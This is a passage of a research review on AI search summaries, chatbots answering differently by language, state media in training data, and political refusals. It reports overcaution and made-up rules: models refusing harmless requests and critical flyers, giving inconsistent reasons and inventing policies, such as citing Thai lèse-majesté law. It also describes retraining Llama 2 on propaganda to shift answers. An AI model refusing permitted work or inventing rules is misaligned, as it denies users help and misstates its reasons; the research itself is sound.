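The biggest jump was for questions about Covid, from 1 percent to 66 percent. In 2024 Google was already answering about half of other health queries with AI, so it had probably held back on Covid deliberately. The researchers connect the jump to President Trump's order in January 2025 ending federal efforts against online misinformation. But two rounds of queries can't date the change to a particular month, let alone show that the order caused it. Google also showed references with only half of its AI answers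 about Covid, compared with 92 percent of the others.

Aral and colleagues also measured how much the text of AI and ordinary results varied in meaning. The AI answers varied less in every category of question, even after the researchers had a model rewrite a sample of both in the same style. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the missing variety consisted of serious views or of extremist sites such as Stormfront.

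### How often people check the sources

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18 percent of their Google searches produced an AI Overview.

| What users did next | With an overview | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on an ordinary result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
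| Clicked on a source cited in the overview | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The researchers collected the results pages in April, so they had to assume that each search had produced much the same page a few weeks earlier. If the links had changed, the researchers would have missed some clicks. They also counted only the first three sources in each overview. Since overviews tend to appear for longer queries and questions, the people who saw them may have wanted something different. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for such features, but the study was not an experiment.

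For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran an experiment in which 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome installed a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual. Over 95 percent of both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

When Google produced an overview, users who saw it averaged 0.38 clicks per search on ordinary links to other websites, compared with 0.61 for users whose overviews were hidden by the extension. Users clicked no ordinary links in 72 percent of searches with the overview and 54 percent without it. The two groups behaved almost identically on searches that produced no overview, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the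 page. Agarwal and Sen later put the drop in clicks at 39.8 percent and reported that links inside the overviews accounted for only about 8 percent of all clicks.

The absolute click rates in the two studies differ widely, probably because the studies counted clicks differently, but the proportional drops are fairly close. More surprisingly, people without overviews reported being just as satisfied with their searches and finding information just as easily. This somewhat weakens the case for direct answers, although two weeks of ratings might not reflect a few seconds saved on each search.

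The remaining 295 participants got Google's chatbot-like AI Mode for every search. Many uninstalled the extension or found a way around it, and those who stayed clicked on other websites even less. The people who stayed probably liked AI more to begin with, so that comparison is only suggestive.

People don't check chatbots' sources much either. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a user study of several chatbots, even ChatGPT's users, the most active, hovered over references only about 22 percent of the time and clicked on them about 12 percent of the time. Users were highly satisfied even with chatbots whose references were less accurate.

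References can still make an answer more believable to people who don't open them. Aral and colleagues cite a large experiment in which links raised trust in AI search results even when the links were wrong or invented. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports that participants who checked random citations trusted the answer no more than one with no citations, but only 83 of the 197 participants who saw citations checked any.

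### Whether a single answer changes what people believe

Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, gave each of 261 people one of three medical questions to research, such as whether traction helps lower back pain. One group saw ten ordinary links. A second group also saw an AI Overview, which the researchers had instructed to give the wrong answer. A third group saw the same overview next to a chatbot that asked questions to help them judge sources but would not answer the medical question.

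| Group | Answered correctly | Opened at least one result |
|---|---|---|
| Links only | 65.9% | 85.2% |
| Links and a wrong overview | 43.2% | 64.2% |
| Links, a wrong overview and the coaching chatbot | 52.2% | 42.4% |

The wrong overview lowered accuracy by about 23 percentage points, but people who saw it were just as confident as those who hadn't. The coaching chatbot did not clearly help. Users spent about three minutes on it and then opened fewer pages. One complained, "if i knew that i wouldnt need you."

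Across all groups, 62 percent of those who opened a result answered correctly, compared with 40 percent of those who didn't. This doesn't prove that clicking helps, because more careful people may open more pages. The experiment also had no group with a correct overview, which might have raised accuracy well above 65.9 percent, so it measures the harm from a wrong answer but not whether overviews do more harm than good.

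*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) deals more directly with contested questions. Each of its 2,004 participants saw a mock results page on one of four publicly debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and the control pages had none. Each kind of summary moved attitudes toward its position by about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25 for benefits and 0.27 for harms). An effect of that size puts the average person who read a summary further toward its position than about 60 percent of the control group.

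That shift is modest, but it came from one short text. Summaries about harms also changed what people intended to do (d = 0.21) and which policies they supported (d = 0.23), while summaries about benefits had no clear effect on either. Placing a summary at the top of the page instead of the middle strengthened its effect on attitudes. Summaries about benefits had a stronger effect on people who knew little about the issue, who are presumably the most likely to look it up.

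The participants saw a page the researchers had made, and the study did not test whether the shift lasted. The summaries were also deliberately one-sided. Neither experiment included an overview that named the competing positions and who held them, as Encarta eventually did for the Armenian genocide. It is therefore unclear how much of the effect comes from having a single answer and how much from its slant.

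## Chatbots that answer differently in different languages, 2022 to 2026

A chatbot's answer can also depend on the language of the question. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the same model answered everyone, with no separate Russian and Ukrainian editions like the Italian edition Microsoft had prepared of Encarta. Researchers soon found that ChatGPT's account of who owned a disputed territory could still change when the user switched languages.

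### Why one model acts like many editions

In pre-training, LLMs learn mostly from web pages, and English usually makes up the largest share of the text. The pages in each language reflect the newspapers, schoolbooks and official statements their writers relied on, so pages in Russian are more likely than pages in Ukrainian to describe Crimea as part of Russia.

The software first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Chinese and English have few tokens in common, and what a model learns from Chinese pages affects its Chinese replies more than its English ones. Its answers to questions in Chinese therefore tend to lean toward the claims found on Chinese pages. The separation is far from complete, since a model can explain in Hindi the chemistry it learned mostly from English.

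The result is something like a set of language editions that nobody planned. As on Wikipedia, the sources available in each language shape the answer. Wikipedia's editors have to judge whether a source is reliable, but an LLM's answer depends partly on how often a claim appears in its training text. A chatbot's user sees only one reply, with no sign that the same question in Arabic would get a different one.

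### BorderLines and the ownership of Ceuta

Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) built the first systematic test of this effect in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*. Their dataset, BorderLines, covers 251 territories from the English Wikipedia's list of territorial disputes. For each territory, it has the same multiple-choice question in English and in the main language of every country that claims the territory, for a total of 726 questions in 49 languages. Translation software can be biased, so the researchers translated a template once per language ("Is XX a territory of YY or ZZ?") and filled in the names separately.

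They scored consistency by comparing answers in pairs. Two answers that name the same country get 100, two that differ get 0, and a territory's score is the average over all its pairs. The paper illustrates the problem with Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast that Morocco claims. The model answers "Spain" in Spanish and English but "Morocco" in Arabic, which gives these scores:

- Spanish and English: 100
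- Spanish and Arabic: 0
- English and Arabic: 0

Ceuta's score is therefore about 33. A model that never changed its answer would score 100 for every territory, but every model in the study averaged well below that.

A second measure shows whether a model favors the country whose language the user is writing in. It covers the 161 territories that one country clearly controls. GPT-4 named the controlling country about 77 percent of the time when the question was in that country's language, and 63 percent of the time in the languages of rival claimants. The bias score is the gap divided by the second figure:

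(76.9 − 63.2) / 63.2 ≈ 0.22, or 22 percent.

When asked about Crimea in Russian, GPT-4 chose Russia and added a note about the international recognition of Ukraine's claim. When asked in Ukrainian, it chose Ukraine and noted that Russia's annexation was illegal. Google Maps went by the user's location, but GPT-4 went by the language of the question, so someone in Kyiv asking in Russian would have been told that Crimea belonged to Russia. The answer did not change with the language in every dispute. GPT-4 said the Golan Heights belonged to Israel in both Hebrew and Arabic, with a note that other countries recognize the area as Syrian.

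Li and colleagues then tried telling GPT-4 how to begin its reply. When it had to start with "As a citizen of" the country whose language it was using, the bias score rose to about 34 percent. When it had to start with "As a UN peacekeeper," the score fell to about 10 percent, and GPT-4 now assigned Crimea to Ukraine in both languages. GPT-4 had evidently learned both accounts, and a few words could change which one it gave. But the peacekeeper instruction did not work reliably. With it, GPT-4 assigned the Golan Heights to Israel in Hebrew and to Syria in Arabic.

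The test probably makes models look more partisan than they would in an ordinary conversation, because the instructions required GPT-4 to choose one country every time. It could not give the best answer about Crimea, which was that Russia controlled it and most governments regarded it as Ukrainian. The word "territory" also blurs the difference between control and legal title. The models the researchers tested are also old. They were GPT-3, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and two families of small open models.

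### Korean, Chinese and Japanese models

A model's answers may depend on its developer as well as the user's language. Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, tried to separate the two by testing models built mainly for Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English, along with GPT-4. They first asked 70 factual questions about "your country," such as its name or telephone code, in all four languages. The models mostly answered for the country associated with the question's language. When asked in Japanese, GPT-4 gave Japan's answer to 57 percent of the questions and the American answer to 21 percent, according to human evaluators.

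Kim and Kim count guessing a country from the user's language as bias, but that seems harsh. A program has no country, so the guess is reasonable. GPT-4 often gave a better reply, saying that it was an AI and had no country.

The second part of their study covered four disputes in East Asia, including who can claim the heritage of the ancient kingdom of Goguryeo and who owns the islets that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima. The model's origin had more influence here. When questions about the three disputes involving Korea demanded a choice, the Korean model favored Korea in 29 of 36 replies across all four languages. The Chinese model was less consistent. When it had to choose on Goguryeo, all three of its replies in Chinese favored China, but in English two favored Korea and one gave no usable answer. The Japanese model did not consistently favor Japan.

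Asked open questions, such as what it thought of a dispute, the Korean model gave a neutral or unusable reply 12 times out of 16. This is further reason to think that multiple-choice tests exaggerate how often a chatbot takes sides. But the study covered only four disputes, with one reply per question, which is too little to settle much. The models other than GPT-4 were also small, and Kim and Kim concede that a company's nationality is only a rough guide to its model's viewpoint.

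### American answers in other languages

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots often answer a question in French with a fact about the United States rather than a French-speaking country, so language alone does not decide the answer. The paper's dataset, LocQA, has 44 questions about facts that vary by country, such as the emergency number or the legal drinking age, and none of the questions names a country. Annotators translated them into 12 languages and recorded the right answer for each of 49 places where people speak those languages, which makes 2,156 items.

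The researchers put the questions to 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, and counted how often replies in languages other than English contained the American answer. Some of these matches are coincidence, because other countries may share an American rule. In the data, the American answer was also a correct local answer 26 percent of the time, but the models gave it in 50 percent of their replies. The gap between these two rates ranged from almost nothing for Falcon 3, a small open model, to 42 percentage points for Grok 4.

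The replies were not all equally bad.

| What the model did | Example | Average share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Added the American answer to a correct local one | Asked in Korean for the international phone code, it listed South Korea, the United States and Japan | 17.5% |
| Chose the local answer that matches the American one | It gave 911 as the emergency number in Spanish, which is right in Mexico and wrong in Spain | 8.7% |
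| Gave the American answer in place of a local one | Asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, it gave the date of the US Constitution | 6.5% |
| Used the United States or English as a comparison | It explained Spanish verb forms and then English ones | 1.4% |

Only the third kind is plainly an error. Listing several countries is sensible when the person asking has not named one, though it is odd that the United States keeps appearing. The headline difference of 24 points therefore overstates how often people got wrong information. An LLM did the scoring, but it agreed with human judgments in 92 percent of a sample of 80.

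The study shows that languages are not isolated from each other. Smaller countries were underrepresented even compared with others that share their language. French replies favored France over Haiti, Mali and Congo, and Spanish replies favored Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Bolivia and Honduras. Representation rose with population, though a country needed about ten times as many speakers to gain 0.19 points on a scale where 1 is a fair share.

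Part of the American tilt comes from post-training, the stage in which a developer shapes how a model responds. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared models before and after training on examples of how to follow instructions, and found that this training increased the American bias in every model family they tested. The trained models gave more answers per question, and the extra answers were often American. However, the same training reduced the imbalance between countries that share a language.

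### State media in the training text

None of these tests traces an answer back to the documents that shaped it. Waight, Yang and colleagues tried to do so in six linked studies, published in *Nature* in May 2026 as *State media control influences large language models*. The first five deal with China, where the government gives newspapers scripted articles to print. Some of the same researchers had previously identified 530,694 of these articles. The team added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping, and called the combined collection state-coordinated media.

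In the first study, they looked for this writing in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. They compared sequences of five words and counted two documents as a match if they shared enough of these sequences. Over 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, about 3 to 24 percent matched, depending on the name.

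Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest came from other websites that had copied the text or used the same official phrases, so a developer who blocked the government's own sites would still collect most of this material. The researchers also calculate that there were 41 times as many matching documents as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. That ratio slightly favors their argument, because it includes copies of the official text but not copies of Wikipedia. When they included copied Wikipedia text, the ratio was 12 to 1.

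OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of it in their models. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it could supply the rest almost exactly. The models completed between 3 and nearly 10 percent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. This is good evidence that the companies had trained on such text, though not necessarily on copies from official sites. Neither study shows that the text changed any answers.

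### Adding propaganda to a model

For the third study, Waight and colleagues changed the training data themselves. They took Llama 2, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pre-training on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news that the government had scripted
- other news from state-controlled media on similar topics and from the same years
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX without state-coordinated text

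They then gave each version the same training in following English instructions, asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese, and had GPT-4o judge whether its replies were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's. The version trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favorable reply almost 80 percent of the time. The other two sets had a similar but weaker effect.

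One question was whether China is an autocracy. The original model answered that it was, as did the model trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country whose socialist system reflected "people's democracy." The training also affected answers in other languages, most strongly in Japanese and in Chinese written with traditional characters, which share many tokens with the simplified characters used on the mainland.

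This is the only one of the six studies that shows training text causing a change in answers. One of *Nature*'s referees objected that the experiment poorly imitated commercial training, because a company mixes propaganda with a vast amount of neutral and critical writing, whereas the experiment fed a small model almost nothing else. The researchers largely accept this and add a second problem, that models give more weight to documents they saw recently. They call the result a plausible mechanism and reproduced it with a newer model, Llama 3.1.

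The objection seems right about the size of the effect, but it is weaker against the comparison between the three sets, because the model was trained on each of them last and in the same quantity. Something about the scripted articles changed the answers more than other Chinese news did.

### The same question in Chinese and English

The fourth study tested commercial models by asking them the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants who read Chinese compared GPT-3.5's replies in pairs. They saw both replies in the same language, sometimes Chinese and sometimes English, so the language didn't reveal which reply answered the Chinese-language question. They judged that reply more favorable to China in 75.3 percent of comparisons. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance.

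An LLM judged the other models' replies. It rated the Chinese reply more favorable to China 68.8 percent of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude 3 Opus. The more capable model from each company had the larger gap, so greater capability did not seem to reduce the problem.

The fifth study used questions that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites, instead of questions written by researchers, and still found the gap. In half of a sample of political requests to ChatGPT in Chinese, users asked it to write something, such as a school essay, so a slanted reply could also end up in text that other people read.

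These comparisons are also experiments, but the researchers varied the language. They prove that asking in Chinese changes the answer. They don't prove that state media is the reason, because Chinese writing differs from English writing in many other ways. They also measure which of two replies is more favorable to the Chinese government. The more favorable reply is not always the less accurate one, since English replies can rely on hostile press coverage and Chinese replies on censored coverage.

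### Thirty-seven countries

If government control of the media causes the gap, the same gap should appear in other countries where the government controls the press. The sixth study covered 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Turkmenistan and Norway, that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their language. This threshold excludes languages such as Spanish and Arabic, in which no single government dominates what people write. The researchers asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in the local language, then compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a ranking by Reporters Without Borders.

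Local-language replies favored the government more in countries where the press was less free. In the countries with the freest press, two of the models showed little difference between languages, while the other two were slightly more critical of the government in the local language. The pattern held when the researchers used other measures of media freedom, and mostly held when they compared the local-language replies with Spanish or Chinese replies instead of English ones.

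The researchers acknowledge that this is a correlation. Countries with a controlled press also tend to differ from free ones in wealth, in how much people write online and in how well models handle their languages. But the study weakens the rival explanation that people write more fondly of their own country in their own language. If that were the cause, the models' answers about Norway would presumably have been more favorable in Norwegian, but they were not noticeably so.

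Separating propaganda from censorship is harder. A government can fill the web with its own articles, remove critical ones, or frighten people out of writing them, and a model trained on what is left would be affected by all three. Only the experiment with Llama isolates the effect of the government's own articles. Developers may also contribute to the gap between languages, for instance if they train models to be careful about political claims mainly in English. Together, the six studies are strong evidence that controlled media changes chatbots' answers, but they don't show how much of the gap in any commercial model comes from it.

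Some of the researchers wrote in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that they "have no evidence that governments were deliberately trying to influence" LLMs in the past. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, makes the same point about this research and a separate report on chatbots' refusals. China's government wrote its scripts for newspaper readers. Now that the effect is publicly known, though, any government has a reason to publish more free text in its own language, while many independent newspapers put their articles behind a paywall.

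### The repeat with newer models

The *Nature* paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and companies had essentially retired the models in it by the time it appeared. The team therefore repeated several of the studies on newer models and published the results on a companion website. According to the site's *Model Audit* page, all nine newer models were more favorable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. They included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3.

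The link with press freedom also held. Good Authority shows the result for GPT-5.5, whose answers in a country's own language favored those in power more where the media was less open. The chart has 38 countries, apparently the original 37 plus China. *Cross-National Audit*, another page on the site, plots China as a reference point alongside the 37.

The repeat differs from the original study. Six LLMs did most of the judging, which reduces the risk that one judge's preferences decide the result. The team also left out any question that a model refused to answer in either language. In the comparison of Chinese and English, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8 percent of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, refused 22.5 percent. Leaving refusals out is probably fairer, because in the original study a refusal usually lost to a real answer, but it means the results for those two models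 cover only the questions they answered in both languages.

DeepSeek V4 Pro had a small gap between languages, with its Chinese replies winning 59 percent of the comparisons. It was the most favorable model to China in both languages. It was fairly consistent between users because it gave English speakers the Chinese government's account too, describing China's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy."

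*Memorization Evidence* reports that newer models also completed more of the state-media phrases from memory. Part of that increase may come from the method, because the team told only the new models to continue the text without comment. Companies have released further models since, but a gap that persisted from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.5 is unlikely to have closed without deliberate work.

### When the answer ought to differ

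Some answers should vary between users. In a smaller study included with the *Nature* paper, Waight and colleagues asked models in various languages when children should be vaccinated. The right age depends on the country, so a model that gave everyone the American schedule would be consistent but often wrong. The results suggest that models were better at giving a country's own schedule when few people elsewhere spoke its language. So the mechanism that brings propaganda into an answer can also bring in correct local information.

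Whether a difference is a fault depends mainly on whether the question leaves out a place that the answer needs.

| Question | Should the answer differ? |
|---|---|
| What is the emergency number? | Yes, by where the user is |
| When should my baby be vaccinated? | Yes, by the country's schedule |
| What are these islets called? | The name can follow the language, preferably with the other name beside it |
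| Who controls Crimea? | No |
| Is China an autocracy? | No |

Even for the first two questions, language doesn't reliably show where a user is. French, for example, is an official language in 29 countries. A Mexican tourist in Madrid who asks for the emergency number in Spanish needs 112, but a chatbot that guesses the country from the language may offer 911. It would be safer to say which country the number is for, or to ask where the user is.

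The last two questions already name the place, so the language they are asked in adds no information about it. Li and colleagues similarly accept that users may want replies suited to their culture, but not that they should get different facts about who owns a territory. Russia and India both regulate how maps show their borders, which can complicate this. But such laws apply to people in a country, so they are no reason for a company to tell a Russian speaker in Riga that Crimea belongs to Russia.

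Replies in two languages don't have to be identical. A Korean reader may need less background on the Dokdo dispute than a Brazilian one, and an Italian reader may want more about Meucci. One can check the replies by translating both and comparing them, as the raters did. If they contradict each other about the same event, at least one is wrong or presents a disputed claim as settled. Leaving out a fact that would change a reader's mind is also a fault, even if every sentence in the reply is true. Encarta's national editions had this second fault in their accounts of the telephone's invention.

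Web search can also make a chatbot's answers differ between languages, because a question in Persian may turn up mostly Persian pages. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer*, an audit of Persian questions about Iran, therefore tests models both with their own search and with a shared one.

Waight and colleagues point out that a company could hide the gap between languages by translating every question before the model answers it. If it translated them into English, people who asked about Xi Jinping in Chinese and in English would get much the same reply, though state media would still be in the training data and could still affect that reply. Someone who asked in Spanish for the emergency number would probably be even more likely to get 911.

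## Chatbots, refusals and government pressure, 2023 to 2026

Chatbots also refuse to answer some questions. Chinese models refuse far more questions about Chinese politics than American models do, partly because Chinese law requires companies to restrict political content. It is harder to explain why an American model would refuse when someone in Australia asks for a flyer criticizing the king of Thailand.

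### China's rules for chatbots

In the summer of 2023 China issued its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on August 15. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Under Article 17, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launch. Companies must also use lawful training data, screen out illegal content and retrain models that produce it.

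The regulator counted 238 services that completed the process in 2024. By November 2025 the total was 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. When Google ran google.cn, the government mostly left search companies to guess what to filter, but it now checks chatbots before the public can use them.

The regulator has also described changes it required. Its account of a campaign from April to July 2025 said that BaiChuan, a Chinese AI company, had stopped using questionable data sources, and that the security company 360 had become better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. The regulator has reason to exaggerate its success, but its account is still direct evidence that the government demands political filtering and that companies work on it.

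### What Chinese models refuse

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by Pan and Xu (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), reports how four Chinese and five American models answered 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions covered events censored on social media, cases in Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Pan and Xu asked nearly every model the full set in 100 separate conversations, in a new random order each time.

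When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of them, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the American models refused more than 2.8 percent. The Chinese models' answers also tended to be shorter, even after Pan and Xu left out the refusals.

Some answers were completely wrong, and Pan and Xu sorted these into three kinds:

- Disputing the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one model replied that no official information in China described him that way.
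- Leaving out the main point. Asked about internet censorship, another replied that the government managed the internet according to law, and did not mention its network filters.
- Making something up. A third described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

The evidence on errors is weaker than the evidence on refusals. DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong about 22 percent of the time, but BaiChuan's rate of 8 percent was within the 6 to 10 percent range of OpenAI's models. The automatic scoring agreed with human judges only 83 percent of the time. A model can also invent a biography just because its training data contains little about the person.

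Pan and Xu then tried to find out whether companies had deliberately restricted the models or the models had just learned from Chinese text, from which decades of censorship had already removed many subjects. They first repeated the questions in English. If Chinese text were the whole cause, refusals should depend mainly on the language of the question. The models refused more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models.

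They also looked separately at 30 of the questions, on less sensitive topics that people can read about on Baidu. The Chinese and American models were much closer on these. A lack of money or skill, or a general tendency to refuse, would presumably have affected the answers to these questions too.

The comparison of languages is the weaker of the two, because Waight and colleagues found that Chinese state media in the training text can also change a model's answers in other languages. Training on propaganda can affect what a model writes about a subject, but it is less clear how it would make a model apologize and decline to answer. Companies usually train models to do that in post-training, or add a separate filter.

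The timing also fits, since the version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the Measures took effect and refused the least. That is only one model, though, and its academic origins could also explain the difference. Pan and Xu acknowledge that their study does not prove the rules caused the refusals. Still, the study and the regulator's own account together make deliberate filtering by far the most likely explanation for much of the gap.

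The filtering also affected harmless questions. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. Their main test missed some of what ordinary users encounter. Ernie Bot responded to certain questions by suggesting a change of topic, and the earlier conversation then disappeared from the user's history.

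### Do models favor their home countries?

*Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek alongside GPT-4o, xAI's Grok and models from Mistral, a French company. In March 2025, the models rated six political leaders and several countries on a scale from 1 (very unfavorable) to 5 (very favorable).

DeepSeek rated China's leader, Xi Jinping, higher than the other models did, especially in simplified Chinese, mainland China's script. But it rated French President Emmanuel Macron even higher, and it gave Taiwan and Japan the best scores of all the places on the list. Mistral rated Macron no higher than the other models did. Grok rated Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, very favorably, although xAI's owner, Elon Musk, was criticizing him at the time. So neither a developer's nationality nor its owner's opinions reliably predicted a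 model's ratings.

DeepSeek can write out its reasoning before it answers. When it rated Xi, this reasoning often mentioned avoiding sensitive topics such as Taiwan, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, and in one case "avoiding commentary on domestic policies." The answer that followed left out the caution and expressed firm support for Xi's leadership. The reasoning shows that DeepSeek had learned to treat Xi as a delicate subject. Chang and colleagues go a little too far in arguing that it directly exposes a rule built into the model, because such text is not a reliable account of why a model gave an answer.

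The researchers also tested whether favoring a leader makes models more likely to accept falsehoods about that leader. They assigned DeepSeek and GPT-4o an opinion of each leader, then asked how far the models agreed with false statements, such as the claim that Vladimir Putin rides bears. The more favorable the assigned opinion, the more the models agreed with flattering falsehoods. But the models may have only been role-playing the assigned opinions, so the test doesn't show that DeepSeek's own mild preference for Xi leads it to repeat falsehoods about him.

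### The Oversight Board's study

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found clearer favoritism in DeepSeek. Its V3.2 model sided with the government in all 60 of its yes-or-no answers about China's leaders and institutions. Another DeepSeek model, R1, did so in 84 percent of its answers about China and 2 percent of those about Turkey. The study's main finding also concerned Western models.

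The Board is a group of experts that reviews Meta's decisions about what to remove from Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta pays for the Board through a trust that Meta does not control. The study included a Meta model, but the Board states that Meta had no part in conducting it.

In March 2026 the Board tested ten models from six companies on ten places. It chose five with laws against criticizing the authorities that the government actively enforces (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that lack such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each place it picked four targets: a named leader, an office, an institution and the government in general. It had seven requests for each target and repeated every request five times:

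10 models × 10 places × 4 targets × 7 requests × 5 repetitions = 14,000.

Technical failures reduced this to 13,524 responses. All the requests were in English and came from an Australian IP address. Human reviewers agreed with the automatic sorting into refusals and answers 97 percent of the time.

| Request | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| A critical protest flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
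| A yes-or-no political opinion | 41% | 41% |
| A justification of violence, or a violent limerick | 94% | 92% |

Only the first gap is statistically significant. After adjusting for the model, place and target, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places. Because there were only ten places, the plausible range is wide, from 2.8 to 27. There were also large differences between models, which the average does not show.

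| Model | Refused flyers and limericks, permissive places | Refused flyers and limericks, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Google made both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, so a company's general attitude to governments can't explain everything.

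### Reasons that did not match

The models often gave reasons for refusing that their other answers contradicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five requests for a flyer against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, once explaining that its rule applied to "any political figure, regardless of country." It also refused all five requests about Xi and all five about the Saudi crown prince, but wrote every flyer the Board requested against Donald Trump and King Charles III. When Gemini 3 Pro refused to write about Xi, it said it did not criticize world leaders, but it wrote all five flyers about Trump.

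Models sometimes cited a foreign law when refusing a request. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write anything that "violates lèse-majesté laws," which punish insults to the Thai monarchy. This reply is poor evidence that Google had a policy of enforcing Thai law in Australia, since models readily make up policies.

The Board cannot tell whether the refusals came from training text, post-training or deliberate restrictions, and its results suggest only a loose link with speech laws. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of the critical requests about Taiwan, which protects free speech, compared with 7.5 percent for the other permissive places. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against Erdoğan, although Turkey prosecutes people for insulting him. The models may have been responding to how dangerous or delicate a subject appeared in their training text, which would only partly match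 speech laws.

Danger to the user is a reasonable concern, because the flyer request began with a statement that there was a protest in the country in question, and distributing a flyer against the king in Bangkok could lead to prison. A good answer would include both a warning and the flyer, because the user can decide whether to take the risk. Because the request placed the protest in that country, the study did not quite test the Board's own example, a protest in Brisbane against events in China. The models probably had no information about the user's location, since a developer's request normally passes only text to the model. The limerick requests, which most models refused less often, are a fairer test because they mentioned no protest.

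The study also used the models directly, with the cloud providers' extra filters switched off, so it does not show what people get in a consumer app. It defined refusal broadly, counting limericks that contained no criticism as refusals.

### How this differs from geoblocking

When a company geoblocks a page in Thailand, Australians can still read it. The company also knows which page it blocked, who demanded the block and why, so it can publish a count or show a notice. If a model has absorbed Thailand's restrictions, they affect its answers to Australians too, without any demand from Thailand or any record of a decision.

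France's data protection authority failed to make Google hide links worldwide, but several AI models now appear to extend speech limits worldwide without a court order. Each user loses less, though, because someone whose model refuses to write a flyer can write it by hand or try Grok, whereas a search engine's users may never learn that a delisted page exists. A refusal matters more when a company or public agency has built a product on a single model and the product's users don't know which one.

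The Oversight Board recommends that AI companies do the following:

- publish government requests that affect a model's output, including requests about its training
- adopt a public policy on government demands that conflict with human rights law
- tell users when a law, company rule or government pressure has influenced an answer, and name the country and the restriction
- look for speech restrictions that models have learned unintentionally, and correct them
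- explain these measures to the businesses and governments that build on their models

Most of this follows the practice of search and social media companies. The notices would be the hardest part. Google could report how many links it had removed only because it had removed them itself, but a chatbot company that never intended a restriction has no record to base a notice on, and it can't rely on the model's explanation.

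Tang (2026) reported in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* that AI companies contacted by the Associated Press (AP) did not immediately reply. Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Esade Business School in Barcelona, who took no part in the study, told the AP that developers should avoid treating thousands of copies of one official story as thousands of independent voices. That might help with slanted answers, but it would do less about refusals that come from post-training.

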